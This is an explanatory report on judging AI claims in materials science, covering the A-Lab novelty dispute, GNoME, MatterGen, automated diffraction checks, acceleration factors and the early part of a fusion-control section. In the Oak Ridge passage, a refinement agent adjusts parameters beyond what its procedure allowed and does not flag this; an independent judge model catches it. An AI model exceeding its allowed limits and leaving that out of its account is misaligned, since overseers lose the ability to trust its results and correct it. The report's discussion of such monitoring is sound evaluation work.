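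This matters because the disordered version was often reported decades ago. In that case, only the ordering makes the compound new, and the claim depends on a peak that the instrument may be unable to detect.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the first major paper from Berkeley's A-Lab. The team picked 58 target compounds that the Materials Project predicted to be stable or very nearly so, and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. In 17 days the laboratory tried 355 recipes and, according to the paper, made 41 of the targets. People obtained two more by regrinding some of the failed samples or heating them to higher temperatures.

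Software trained on published syntheses proposed the first recipes. If the target made up less than half of the product, a planner suggested others. For a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, the early recipes stopped at two intermediate compounds that had almost no energy to gain by reacting further. The planner found ingredients that formed a different intermediate, and the target then made up 75 per cent of the sample.

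The analysis was also automatic. One program identified the crystals in each pattern and another ran the Rietveld refinement. According to the supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, as the corrected paper is now titled, the team trained the second program by rewarding it for lowering R_wp in few steps. They trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of a single lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two familiar compounds. This was narrow preparation for analysing 58 targets containing 33 elements.

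The program could adjust the cell dimensions, crystal size, strain and proportions, but not how elements shared a site, so it could not discover disorder by itself. It could change each cell length by up to 10 per cent before the software reset it. Some leeway was necessary because computed cells are on average about 4 per cent too large in volume, or a little over 1 per cent in length. But the cell lengths of related compounds can differ by less than 10 per cent. Five of the reported compounds were lead antimony oxides, whose known versions have cell lengths within 1.5 per cent of one another.

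### What the critics found

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 compounds and concluded that none of them was new. The critics, chemists at Princeton and University College London, praised the robotics and the recipe planning. They objected to the identification of the products. Berkeley had classed 36 samples as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the sample. The critics found at least one of four errors in 35 of these:

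- In 18 cases the fit was so poor that it could not support the claim, often because it missed strong peaks.
- In 8 cases the team had predicted an ordered structure but fitted a different one, usually a disordered version.
- In 24 cases there was no evidence for the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known.
- In 3 cases the identification was right, but the compound was already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally determined structures.

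Mg₃NiO₄ shows how such a check works. The predicted structure, in which magnesium and nickel atoms are arranged in a regular order, should produce an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. The cell length also fits a random mixture of the two metals. In such a mixture, called a solid solution, the cell length changes roughly in proportion to the composition. Pure magnesium oxide has a cell length of 4.214 ångströms, pure nickel oxide 4.172 and the A-Lab's sample 4.203. The sample is therefore about 26 per cent of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, very close to the 25 per cent expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel. Chemists have studied these mixtures as catalysts for years.

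The five lead antimony oxides were closely related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. In 1985 and 1986, a research group had reported disordered versions with the same metals. For a barium zirconium tin oxide, Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the critics got a much better fit from four known substances, two of which were unreacted ingredients. This sample probably failed the first of the five questions.

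Leeman and colleagues argue that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims a new material. They say that, besides looking for signs of the intended compound, researchers should test every known compound that might plausibly have formed, and should prefer an explanation without a new material if it works equally well. An automated laboratory can easily neglect this. The A-Lab's software used the amount of the target present to decide whether to try another recipe, and stopped searching once that amount exceeded 50 per cent.

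The critique has limits too. The critics did not have the original data, so they traced the patterns from published figures, and they did not claim that their fits were definitive. For several compounds, they showed only that evidence for ordering was missing, not that the samples were disordered. They marked none of the four errors against the calcium iron phosphate, but they also say they could provisionally match all 18 phosphates, including this one, to known materials.

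### The correction

In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in 2026, more than two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. By "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, and chemists might already have known some of the compounds. They removed the word from the title. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. It confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes, but the other four were inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. The team removed another compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, from the count because it had been included in the training data by mistake.

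The number 36 appears in both the critique and the correction, but it refers to different sets of compounds.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 58 | Targets in the 2023 paper |
| 41 | Targets that the paper said the A-Lab had made |
| 43 | Those 41, plus two that people obtained by further grinding or heating |
| 36, in the critique | Those of the 43 that made up more than half of their sample; the other seven were partial successes |
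| 40 | The original 41, minus the compound in the training data |
| 36, in the correction | Those 40, minus the four inconclusive ones |
| 57 | The original 58 targets, minus the compound in the training data |
| 0 | Compounds that Leeman and colleagues accept as new to science |

The success rate therefore fell from 71 per cent (41 of 58) to 63 per cent (36 of 57). The critique and the correction both give a count of 36, but a strict reader would exclude some compounds from each. The critique's count includes the two that needed human help, and the correction's includes partly disordered versions of the targets, as Di Gianluca and colleagues point out.

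The team has a better case than the headline number of zero would lead readers to think. In its 2023 paper, it defined the targets as new to the laboratory and stated that only 52 of the 58 had no known synthesis report. It also disclosed that it had used disordered structures where the ordered ones fitted badly. If the aim is to test whether a machine can work out a recipe, a compound missing from its training data is a fair test, even if a chemist made it decades ago. The reanalysis could also draw on the original measurements, which the critics lacked.

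The critics were right about novelty, and the correction largely concedes this. Few readers would have taken the abstract's "41 novel compounds" to mean compounds new only to a piece of software, and the correction gives no count of those new to science. It is less clear whether the A-Lab made its targets. The two sides' accounts of many of the disordered samples are compatible, because the authors count a partly disordered version of a target as a success and the critics count it as a known compound. But they cannot both be right about all the poor fits, since the critics considered 18 fits worthless as evidence and the authors found only four compounds inconclusive. Besides their own fits, the critics cite another group that made one of the targets, a barium sodium tantalum vanadium oxide, and found a different structure from the predicted one.

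The removed compound is an example of leakage, in which the answers to a test get into the system's training data. A high score may then reflect memory. One compound in 58 hardly changes the success rate, but it did not meet the paper's definition of novelty. Leakage is harder to rule out for newer laboratories whose planners are language models. The A-Lab team could search its own training data for a compound, but a laboratory that rents a commercial model usually cannot search that model's training data, which may well include every paper on the subject.

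Ferreira da Silva and colleagues see the correction as a sign that producing candidate discoveries has become easier than verifying them. The 2023 paper had already passed peer review when outside chemists raised the objections, based on the pictures in its supplement.

### GNoME's predicted materials

On the day the A-Lab paper appeared, Google DeepMind published a much longer list. Its model GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had produced 2.2 million crystal structures, and the company predicted that 380,000 of them were stable. The list comes from calculations, so it can help answer the five questions only after somebody tries to make the materials.

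"Stable" has a particular meaning here. For each structure, researchers calculate

margin = energy of the compound − energy of the best mixture of competing compounds

using the same atoms on both sides. If the margin is negative, the compound should not break down into the others. If it is positive, the compound lies "above the hull", in the field's jargon, and would gain energy by breaking down. The calculation assumes an ordered crystal at absolute zero. Furnaces often run at around 1,000 °C, where randomness itself helps to stabilise a crystal and disordered versions have an advantage. A missing competitor also distorts the result, since a compound can look stable only because nobody has calculated the one that would beat it.

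In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions in the journal *Chemistry of Materials* and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Part of the problem is that some predictions are ordered versions of known disordered compounds, which Leeman and colleagues also noticed when they looked at a small fraction of the GNoME database. Another part is that new compositions are easy to generate. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that anyone can predict an essentially infinite number of compounds by changing the proportions in a known solid solution, and that most will be of no interest. In Juelsholt's view, such a prediction matters only if the combination or region is unexplored or the exact composition improves a property.

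Google DeepMind's best evidence is that other researchers had independently made more than 736 of GNoME's new materials. This supports the claim that the model can identify compounds that exist. It is little evidence of how often a chemist who picks an untried entry will succeed, because these researchers were not choosing from GNoME's list. The 736 are about 0.2 per cent of the 380,000 materials, which is not a success rate either because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

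Di Gianluca and colleagues came closer to measuring a success rate. At the University of Florida, they tried to make 34 predicted compounds from three public databases by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Eight formed the predicted ordered structure or another ordered structure of the same composition. Three of the eight were already known. Two were partly new. Chemists had reported the composition of one in 1974 without its structure, and the other had a structure already known at a different composition. The remaining three were new by the strictest standard, and all of them contain platinum. Of the 26 failures, ten formed a disordered structure related to the predicted one, eleven separated into several phases, and five formed some other solid solution or could not be identified.

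Some of the compounds that failed to form by arc melting might form by another method. The success rate also depends heavily on how chemists choose their targets. The Florida team describes an earlier study in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed. The chemists in that study kept to one well-understood chemical family and favoured compounds with large stability margins. In another study, on sulfides and selenides, none of 15 formed.

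Of the 31 Florida targets listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. The team also found that some simple filters would have helped in choosing targets. Eleven of the targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, a negative margin in one particular database and no sign that their atoms would shift spontaneously into another arrangement. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team identified these filters after seeing the results, so they still need testing on new targets, but a laboratory could apply them with very little effort before committing a month of furnace time.

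### MatterGen's highlighted compound

MatterGen, which Microsoft presented in January 2025, generates crystal structures that should have a property the user specifies. As a demonstration, Microsoft's team asked for a very hard material, chose the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆, and had it made. The team reported that the sample was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing sites in a ratio of one to two.

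Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues that this was a known compound. Chemists reported TaCrO₄ in 1971 and the next year published its structure, in which the two metals share sites equally. The reference data that Microsoft's team used to check for novelty included TaCrO₄, and MatterGen's training data contained three ordered versions of it.

The novelty check apparently missed the match because the predicted crystal was ordered while the known one was disordered, and because crystallographers can describe the same structure in several equivalent ways. Here the two descriptions differ by a quarter turn, and after the rotation the oxygen atoms are in the same places to within measurement error. Software that compares structures needs to account for both disorder and equivalent descriptions, or it can count a known crystal as new.

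Juelsholt also found a fault in the refinement. The model includes a number for how much the atoms in the crystal vibrate, because vibration weakens some peaks. In Microsoft's refinement, this number was zero, which is physically impossible. An error in it can shift the estimated share of each element, because both affect the heights of the peaks. With a realistic value, the metal sites came out as 43 per cent tantalum and 57 per cent chromium, closer to the known compound than to the predicted one. The estimated share of leftover chromium oxide, an impurity, rose from 2 to 10 per cent.

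Some points favor Microsoft. Juelsholt concedes that nobody had reported the exact one-to-two composition before. The new fit needed a correction for an instrument whose details were unavailable, so the composition it gave might also be wrong. However, that composition barely changed when Juelsholt fixed the vibration at other plausible values. Juelsholt did not contact Microsoft's team before publishing. The team had already acknowledged that disorder is a problem for generated structures, and it had put its raw data online, which let an outsider repeat the analysis.

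The compound also does poorly on the fifth question. Microsoft's team measured its bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, at 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound. If the aim was a hard material, a literature search would have found a better one that had already been made. One example does not show that MatterGen's other predictions are already known, and Juelsholt found no other known compounds among those the team had released, apart from a group of disordered iron oxides.

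### What better automated checks look like

The simplest improvement is to have the software consider more alternatives to the intended compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues built an automated search that compared each pattern with reported structures and with every entry for the same three elements in the prediction databases. They added a fully disordered version of each ordered structure. The program then ranked combinations of structures by how well they matched the pattern, how stable they were and whether the proportions added up to what had gone into the furnace. For the best candidates, the team compared ordered and disordered fits directly. A laboratory that did this routinely would catch many of the errors that Leeman and colleagues found, or would at least report that the data were inconclusive.

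Language models can now run the refinement. *Rongzai agent* (2026) reports that, in tests on neutron diffraction data, its agent reached a lower R_wp than human specialists on three of five samples. This is useful if it saves a specialist's time. But the A-Lab's program had also learned to reduce R_wp, and a lower value does not show that the structural model is correct. An overseer should ask what other criteria the agent's refinements must meet.

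Shin and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, built an agent that has to satisfy eleven criteria written by a scientist. Six cover the result and the report, such as whether the identification is correct and the chemistry plausible. The other five cover how the agent worked, including whether it inspected the plots and acted on what it saw. A separate AI model scores each run, and each criterion has a pass mark. The agent can look at the fitted curves as images and zoom in on small peaks, much as a crystallographer would.

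The team tested the agent on one battery material, which they had scanned for periods ranging from about a minute and a half to four hours. Short scans are noisy, so the procedure allows only a few adjustable parameters. On the four-hour scan, the agent produced a plausible fit with an R_wp of 5.8 per cent, good enough to pass on score alone. But it had also adjusted parameters that the procedure did not permit, so the judge failed it. The agent did not flag the problem itself. The judge caught it using criteria that the agent could not edit. This seems to be the right design for a check, though it can catch only the problems that the scientist thought to write criteria for.

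The agent also failed on a ten-minute scan, although the judge scored its reasoning highly. The team attributes the failure to a report format that the automatic checks could not read. A laboratory that adopts such a system should therefore expect to spend some staff time on false alarms. The more serious limitation is that every sample was a single known compound. The team did not test the agent on mixtures, weak impurities or identifying an unknown, which is where the A-Lab went wrong.

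Current models may be more reliable at checking an analysis than at doing one. *AutoXRD* (2026), which tested models on measured X-ray and neutron patterns, found that they did best at assessing a refinement's history and deciding whether to accept its result. They were substantially weaker at working out the unit cell, measuring the proportions of a mixture and carrying out the refinement. A laboratory could therefore have one model challenge another's fit, but the two may make the same mistakes, especially if they are closely related. At Oak Ridge, for example, both the agent and the judge were versions of Claude.

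### Where an expert or a second measurement is still necessary

X-ray diffraction cannot show how two elements are ordered in a crystal if they have nearly the same number of electrons, however good the software is. Neutron diffraction often can, because neutrons scatter from nuclei rather than electrons. Researchers used neutrons to show that nickel and cobalt are partly ordered in a phosphate of the same type as several of the A-Lab's targets. Neutron sources are large shared facilities with limited time, so a laboratory that makes dozens of samples a week can send only a few. It makes sense to send those that count as new compounds only because of their ordering.

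Composition also needs its own measurement. The A-Lab's claimed calcium nickel phosphate should have almost the same X-ray pattern as a known calcium-free nickel phosphate, so the pattern could not show whether any calcium had entered the crystal. An electron microscope with an X-ray detector can map the elements grain by grain, and chemical analysis can measure the average for the whole powder. Because the average is misleading in a mixture, chemists usually want a nearly pure sample, and Leeman and colleagues considered the A-Lab's threshold of 50 per cent far too low.

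Checking novelty requires a literature search by someone who knows the chemistry. The A-Lab team chose compounds that the Materials Project marked as "theoretical", a label meant for compounds absent from the ICSD. Di Gianluca and colleagues found an yttrium tin copper compound with this label that had been in the ICSD all along. They needed a second, more thorough search to discover that three of their own products were already known. They used Claude to search the literature and run refinements, but made the final choices of structure and interpretation themselves. A claim of novelty should therefore define the term, list the databases searched and give a date. The date matters because three of the A-Lab's compounds entered the literature after Google DeepMind had taken its copy of the ICSD.

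These checks take hours or days per compound, so no laboratory can do them for every sample, and most samples do not need them. An automatic reading is enough for a failed recipe that goes into the planner's records. Before a compound appears in a paper, a patent or a press release, an expert should approve and sign the fit, and the laboratory should make at least one measurement of another kind. The laboratory should also keep the raw pattern and some of the powder. Leeman and colleagues had to trace curves from a figure because they lacked the raw patterns. Without the powder, nobody can settle the status of the A-Lab's four inconclusive compounds unless a laboratory makes them again.

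## Judging whether materials research has become faster

Because these checks are slow, a laboratory can double the number of samples it makes without confirming any more materials. People who say that AI has sped up materials research may be referring to any of four quantities, and each can improve without the others.

| Quantity | How it can look better without useful progress |
|---|---|
| Samples per day | The laboratory makes easier samples, or counts spots on a wafer |
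| Experiments needed to reach a target | The comparison is with a poor method, or leaves out the experiments that trained the planner |
| Confirmed discoveries | The laboratory loosens its definition of "new" or "confirmed" |
| Materials in use | Difficult to inflate, but the count takes years to move and depends on prices and factories as well as research |

Berkeley's lithium chloride campaign, for instance, made hundreds of samples, none of which conducted as well as battery designers want.

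### The acceleration factor

To judge a planner separately from the robots, researchers count experiments instead of days. The acceleration factor is

AF = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the planner needs

where both have to reach the same target. If picking recipes at random takes 60 experiments and the planner takes 10, the factor is 6.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected the published acceleration factors. Its search found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, of which only about 40 per cent tried to benchmark performance. The 33 factors it lists range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and about half lie between 3 and 18. A factor below 1 would mean that the planner did worse than the method it was compared with. This must sometimes happen, so laboratories probably publish the comparisons that went well.

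Only seven of the 33 values come from running both methods on real equipment. Another 19 come from replays, in which the planner picks a recipe from a table of finished experiments and the computer looks up the result. Replays require no new experiments, but the planner can choose only recipes that somebody has already tried, and any error in the original measurement stays in the table. The remaining seven values come from computer models.

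The target also affects the factor. Suppose a fraction q of all possible recipes would meet it. By the formula that Adesiji and colleagues use for random sampling, a random search has an even chance of success after

n = ln(½) / ln(1 − q)

experiments. That is 69 experiments if one recipe in a hundred is good enough, and 693 if only one in a thousand is. A planner that needed 14 experiments for the easier target and 28 for the harder one would have a factor of about 5 or about 25, with no change to the planner or the laboratory. Something similar happened when Gongora and colleagues searched for tough mechanical structures. Their planner's factor was 18 if the target was the best design in the reference campaign, and 56 if it was the best design that the planner itself had found within a time limit.

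### What the planner is competing against

The values in the survey differ a lot by reference method.

| Reference method | Number of values | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grid or similar evenly spread design | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Random picks | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| A person | 2 | 1.3 | both 1.3 |

The problems also differ from row to row, so the reference method does not explain all of the gap. But an evenly spread design is easy to beat, because it fixes the number of experiments in advance and can place many of them in regions where nothing changes. Four of the seven comparisons on real equipment used this kind of design as the reference, and none used a person.

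One of those four shows how much the result can depend on which experiments are counted. Bateni and colleagues built a laboratory called Smart Dope to make quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, with nine variables to adjust. Their 150 evenly spread experiments reached a light yield of 151 per cent, and the planner then reached 158 per cent in four rounds. The survey lists a factor of 37.5, which is 150 divided by 4. However, the planner had learned from those same 150 experiments. If they are counted, it took 154 experiments to reach 158 per cent, four more than the evenly spread design took to reach 151 per cent.

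In the first of the two comparisons with people, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, and the planner took 10. A planner has little room to improve on experts when there is only one variable to adjust. The second comparison tested random picks, rather than a planner, against a person. The random picks did better by a factor of 1.3, so random search can be a harder baseline to beat than a person.

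Adesiji and colleagues also describe a more demanding test, by Shields and colleagues, which has no acceleration factor. Fifty expert chemists and a planner separately tried to raise the yield of a reaction, using a large set of existing results with ten variables. The chemists were ahead by 15 per cent over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the planner had overtaken their average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions in the set, which none of the chemists found. This is better evidence than most acceleration factors because it compares the planner with the alternative a laboratory would really use. It also suggests that a planner has less to offer when experiments are so slow that the team can run only a few.

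A laboratory that can run a very large number of experiments also gains less from a planner. In the surveyed studies, the planner's advantage over random selection usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank. With four variables, the peak would come after 40 to 80 experiments, which a laboratory making 100 samples a day could pass on the first day. An overseer who multiplies a gain in throughput by an acceleration factor could therefore overstate the total speedup.

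The factor also leaves out human work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* warns that parallel instruments, easier tests, omitted setup time or uncounted labour can raise a claimed speed-up even as the same resources yield fewer confirmed findings. Ten furnaces working side by side may finish a campaign in a tenth of the time, but they use as many furnace-hours as one furnace would. The survey article recommends reporting calendar time, operating time and human work alongside any speed-up factor, and showing extra parallel capacity separately. For the A-Lab, human work would include the hours graduate students spend answering its alerts at night.

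### Why faster synthesis may barely shorten a project

Even a fairly measured speedup factor covers only part of the work of developing a useful material. Suppose a 60-month project has four rounds of making and testing candidates, each with 1.5 months of synthesis and 4.5 months of testing, followed by 36 months of scaling up production. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

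| Change | Synthesis | Testing | Scale-up | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 | 36 | 60 |
| Synthesis ten times faster | 0.6 | 18 | 36 | 54.6 |
| Half as many rounds | 3 | 9 | 36 | 48 |
| Both | 0.3 | 9 | 36 | 45.3 |

If synthesis makes up a tenth of the work in a project, making it ten times faster shortens the project by 9 per cent, and making it instant would shorten the project by only 10 per cent. In general, if a step takes up a fraction p of a project and becomes k times faster, the whole project takes 1 − p + p/k of its former time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

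Halving the number of rounds helps more, because each skipped round saves a slow test as well as a quick synthesis. In this example, an acceleration factor of 2 saves more time than a tenfold gain in throughput. Extra samples can even make things worse. If the test equipment can take eight candidates a month and the robots deliver 100, 92 join a queue every month and somebody has to decide which to drop.

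The strongest argument for automated laboratories is therefore that they will choose better candidates and reject bad ones sooner. A laboratory can test this by recording how many of its candidates survive each later stage and comparing that with its record from before it had robots. In this example, the scale-up figures would not be available for years.

### The confirmed results of 2025 and 2026

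The clearest gains from automated laboratories in this period are improvements towards a target. OpenAI's project on Ginkgo's machines cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent, SynAgent found the temperatures that give good lithium cobalt oxide crystals, and Berkeley's agents raised the conductivity of several chlorides. The 40 per cent saving measures how good the result was, but does not show how many reactions another method would have needed. All these results were measured on physical samples, but none is a new material in use.

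The results that look more like discoveries mostly came from AI systems whose proposals people then tested. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues list several from biomedicine. One group of AI agents designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes Covid-19. Researchers made them and showed that they bound to variants of the virus. Other systems proposed new uses for existing drugs, and laboratory tests supported these proposals. In all these cases, people chose the problem and carried out the experiments. At least one celebrated result was a mechanism that human researchers had already worked out but not yet published.

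Superconductors provide the best recent example in materials. In July 2026, 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, reported on ElementsClaw, an AI agent from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, Renmin University and Alibaba's Damo Academy. It screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of computing on one graphics processor, or the equivalent spread over several, and predicted 68,000 superconductors. The main international database, built up over decades, lists about 2,000. The researchers then made four of the predicted materials and confirmed that all four superconduct:

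- Hf₂₁Re₂₅, which was already in a crystal database but which nobody had recognised as a superconductor
- Zr₄VRe₇, for which the database had the wrong structure
- HfZrRe₄, which the AI designed from scratch
- Zr₃ScRe₈, which it proposed by analogy with a similar structure

Chang (2026), in *Can Alibaba's AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*, covered the same four compounds. The predictions took little time, at roughly 24 structures a second. The four successes are promising, but they are a tiny and presumably hand-picked sample, so we cannot infer from them how many of the other 67,996 candidates would work. At the A-Lab's average of six or seven samples a day, trying each candidate once would take almost 30 years.

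The four superconductors have practical drawbacks. The best of them superconducts only below 6.5 kelvin, or about −267 °C, whereas the niobium–titanium wire in hospital scanners does so up to somewhat more than 9 kelvin. All four contain rhenium, one of the rarest metals in the Earth's crust. Physicists may still learn something from them, and the team has opened its database to anyone who wants to try the remaining materials.

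A month earlier, Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026) announced two superconductors that physicists had found with machine learning. The "thousands more" in the headline is a forecast, not a count of discoveries.

### What the private laboratories have published

Private companies have raised far more money for automated laboratories than most academic groups could, but their published evidence is limited. Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars for what it calls AI science factories. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues named Lila and Periodic Labs among the best-funded efforts and noted that several of these efforts had published little peer-reviewed validation.

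Periodic's record can be followed from its launch, when American Bazaar (2025) reported its plan for a laboratory in Menlo Park, California, where robots would run experiments on an enormous scale, guided by the company's researchers. AI would analyse the results, and the founders hoped it would eventually design the experiments. In Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*, co-founder Liam Fedus said that another reason to build laboratories is that they produce negative results.

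About a year later, in September 2026, the company reported on its progress, chiefly Periodic Neon, a trillion-parameter model that reads X-ray diffraction patterns. According to DeepTech深科技's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026), Periodic started from Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download, and has connected the new model to its materials laboratory. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) adds that Periodic trained the model further on data from that laboratory, and that the model outscored GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark Periodic had built.

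A model that reads diffraction patterns well would be valuable, since misread patterns caused most of the A-Lab's problems. But it is a tool for making discoveries and should not itself count as a discovery. The benchmark is also Periodic's own, and a model trained on one laboratory's instruments may do less well on another's. Before buying such a model, an overseer could ask for its results on patterns from an outside laboratory, including mixtures and samples that contain no new compound.

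Companies have legitimate reasons to publish late, such as patents and competitors, so the absence of papers is weak evidence that their laboratories do not work. But without papers, nobody outside the companies can count their confirmed discoveries, and a funder or regulator who relies on their announcements has, at best, the kind of evidence in the first row of the table.

### The study that MIT disowned

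For about six months, one paper seemed to have measured the effect of AI on a whole industrial laboratory. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" in November 2024 and submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. According to The Decoder, he claimed that at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers, teams using an AI tool produced 44 per cent more new materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and generated 17 per cent more product innovations than teams working without AI.

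The claim spread quickly. *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service all cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Two of MIT's leading economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had praised it.

Acemoglu and Autor later came to doubt the research and took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had told the author to ask the preprint server to withdraw the paper, and when he did not, it wrote to the server itself. He was no longer at MIT by then. The university cited student privacy laws and did not disclose its findings, so the public record does not establish whether the data were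 fabricated, altered or flawed in some other way.

The claimed gain shrinks from materials to patents to products, as a reader would expect when testing and scale-up are slow. That pattern made the numbers easy to believe, but readers could not check them because they had only the author's tables about a company he did not name. By contrast, outside chemists could challenge the A-Lab's claims because the team had published its diffraction patterns.

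Before relying on a productivity study of this kind, an overseer should find out who besides the author has handled the raw data and whether the company will confirm that the study took place. Forecasts about AI and science from late 2024 or early 2025 are also worth checking, because they may use the 44 per cent figure. MIT's statement leaves the question of whether AI helps materials scientists as open as it was before the paper appeared.

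### More papers on fewer topics

Hao and colleagues, in *Nature*, studied output across science rather than within one company. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues' summary of this large-scale analysis, researchers who work with AI publish more papers and receive more citations, but the overall range of topics scientists study narrows.

Researchers who took up AI early have published more papers than their colleagues, but the number of papers is a poor measure of any of the four quantities, because a paper may or may not contain a confirmed discovery. The tools also may not have caused the whole difference, since these researchers may already have been more productive or better funded.

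The narrowing is harder to dismiss, because automated laboratories could cause it in several ways. Statistical planners need data, and language models did worse in the Argonne tests on processes that seldom appear in the literature, so both favour well-studied chemistry. Equipment adds to the effect. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that hardware has advanced more slowly than software, and that a largely fixed apparatus suits optimisation better than open-ended discovery. A laboratory with box furnaces and a pellet press, for example, will tend to study powders that can be heated in a box furnace. Reviewers who approve one campaign at a time would not notice this, so somebody should look at a year's campaigns together and ask which questions the laboratory turned down because they did not suit its machines.

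### Verification as the bottleneck

The main conclusion Ferreira da Silva and colleagues reach in their July 2026 roadmap is that the hard part is now verifying candidate discoveries rather than producing them. They think this limits autonomous science more than the ability of the models does.

The evidence from materials mostly supports them. ElementsClaw is the most striking case, with 68,000 predictions and four confirmed compounds. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* shows a gap between prediction and synthesis even before laboratory work begins. The company asked seven language models to find heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. The models averaged between 1.3 and 4.0 new materials per run by calculation, but only one material among all their proposals had a plausible route to synthesis. Stronger models have appeared since and may well be better at proposing routes,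 but somebody would still have to test those routes in a laboratory.

Results can be easier to check in mathematics than in materials science. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, each result taking on average as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Some came with proofs that a computer can check line by line, but no program can check in this way whether an alloy cracks when heated. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes a similar comparison for biology, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

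Fedus has said that soon after Periodic set up a small laboratory, its scientists and engineers told the company that they could not make sense of all the data and needed help. Periodic responded by using more AI. That may be the only practical way to handle so much data, but someone then has to establish that the AI interprets it correctly.

Proposing a stable crystal has become easy, but it is still difficult to propose one that is new, possible to make and better than the materials already in use. If planners improved at this, laboratories would have fewer candidates to verify, and that would help relieve the bottleneck, just as faster checks would.

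The roadmap stated that no AI agent had both made and confirmed a new discovery. The most advanced systems fall short of this in different ways. Those that reason most independently rely on people to run the experiments, while those that make samples most independently have had their claims of novelty challenged. The systems that complete the whole cycle without people do so only on computers.

Nothing reported between July and early December 2026 clearly overturns this statement for materials. In the ElementsClaw work, people did the synthesis. In late August, Zitnik noted that laboratories had confirmed findings from several AI scientists, but still called the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "often anecdotal". The models are improving so quickly that the statement could go out of date in any month. A convincing counterexample would need a full record of what people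 did, a dated novelty search, and a second laboratory that made the material and measured the same property.

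## Judging what AI has achieved in fusion research

Fusion results are much harder to repeat than materials results. A second laboratory can remake a disputed powder, but each large fusion machine is different and time on it is scarce. Claims about AI in fusion therefore often rest on a few shots, and sometimes on none. The claims also cover very different uses, from software that only speeds up a calculation to software that sets the magnet voltages during a shot.

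| Use | What the software decides | When people can intervene | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing on the machine; it replaces a slow calculation | Before anyone acts on the answer | Comparisons with past shots and slower programs |
| Design | Which shapes of coil, fuel capsule or plasma look promising | During the years before construction | Mostly simulation |
| Choice of operating plan | The settings for a coming shot | Before the shot, when operators enter the plan | A few real shots |
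| Prediction of instabilities | When to raise an alarm | Depends on what the alarm triggers | Past shots and some live tests |
| Real-time control | Commands to magnets, heating or gas during the shot | Hardly at all, except to end the shot | Real shots on several tokamaks, in small numbers |

A predictor moves down a row when a control system starts acting on its alarm. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that estimates the probability of a particular instability in DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. When the estimate passes 10 per cent, the control system re-aims one microwave source at the place where the instability would form, and at 20 per cent it re-aims a second.

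### How software learned to shape a plasma

The best-known learned controller ran on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high and 19 control coils. Engineers normally calculate the coil currents in advance and add separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to redo much of this work for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced the precalculated currents and separate controllers with one neural network.

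In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error. At each step it observes the situation, acts and receives a reward, r, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

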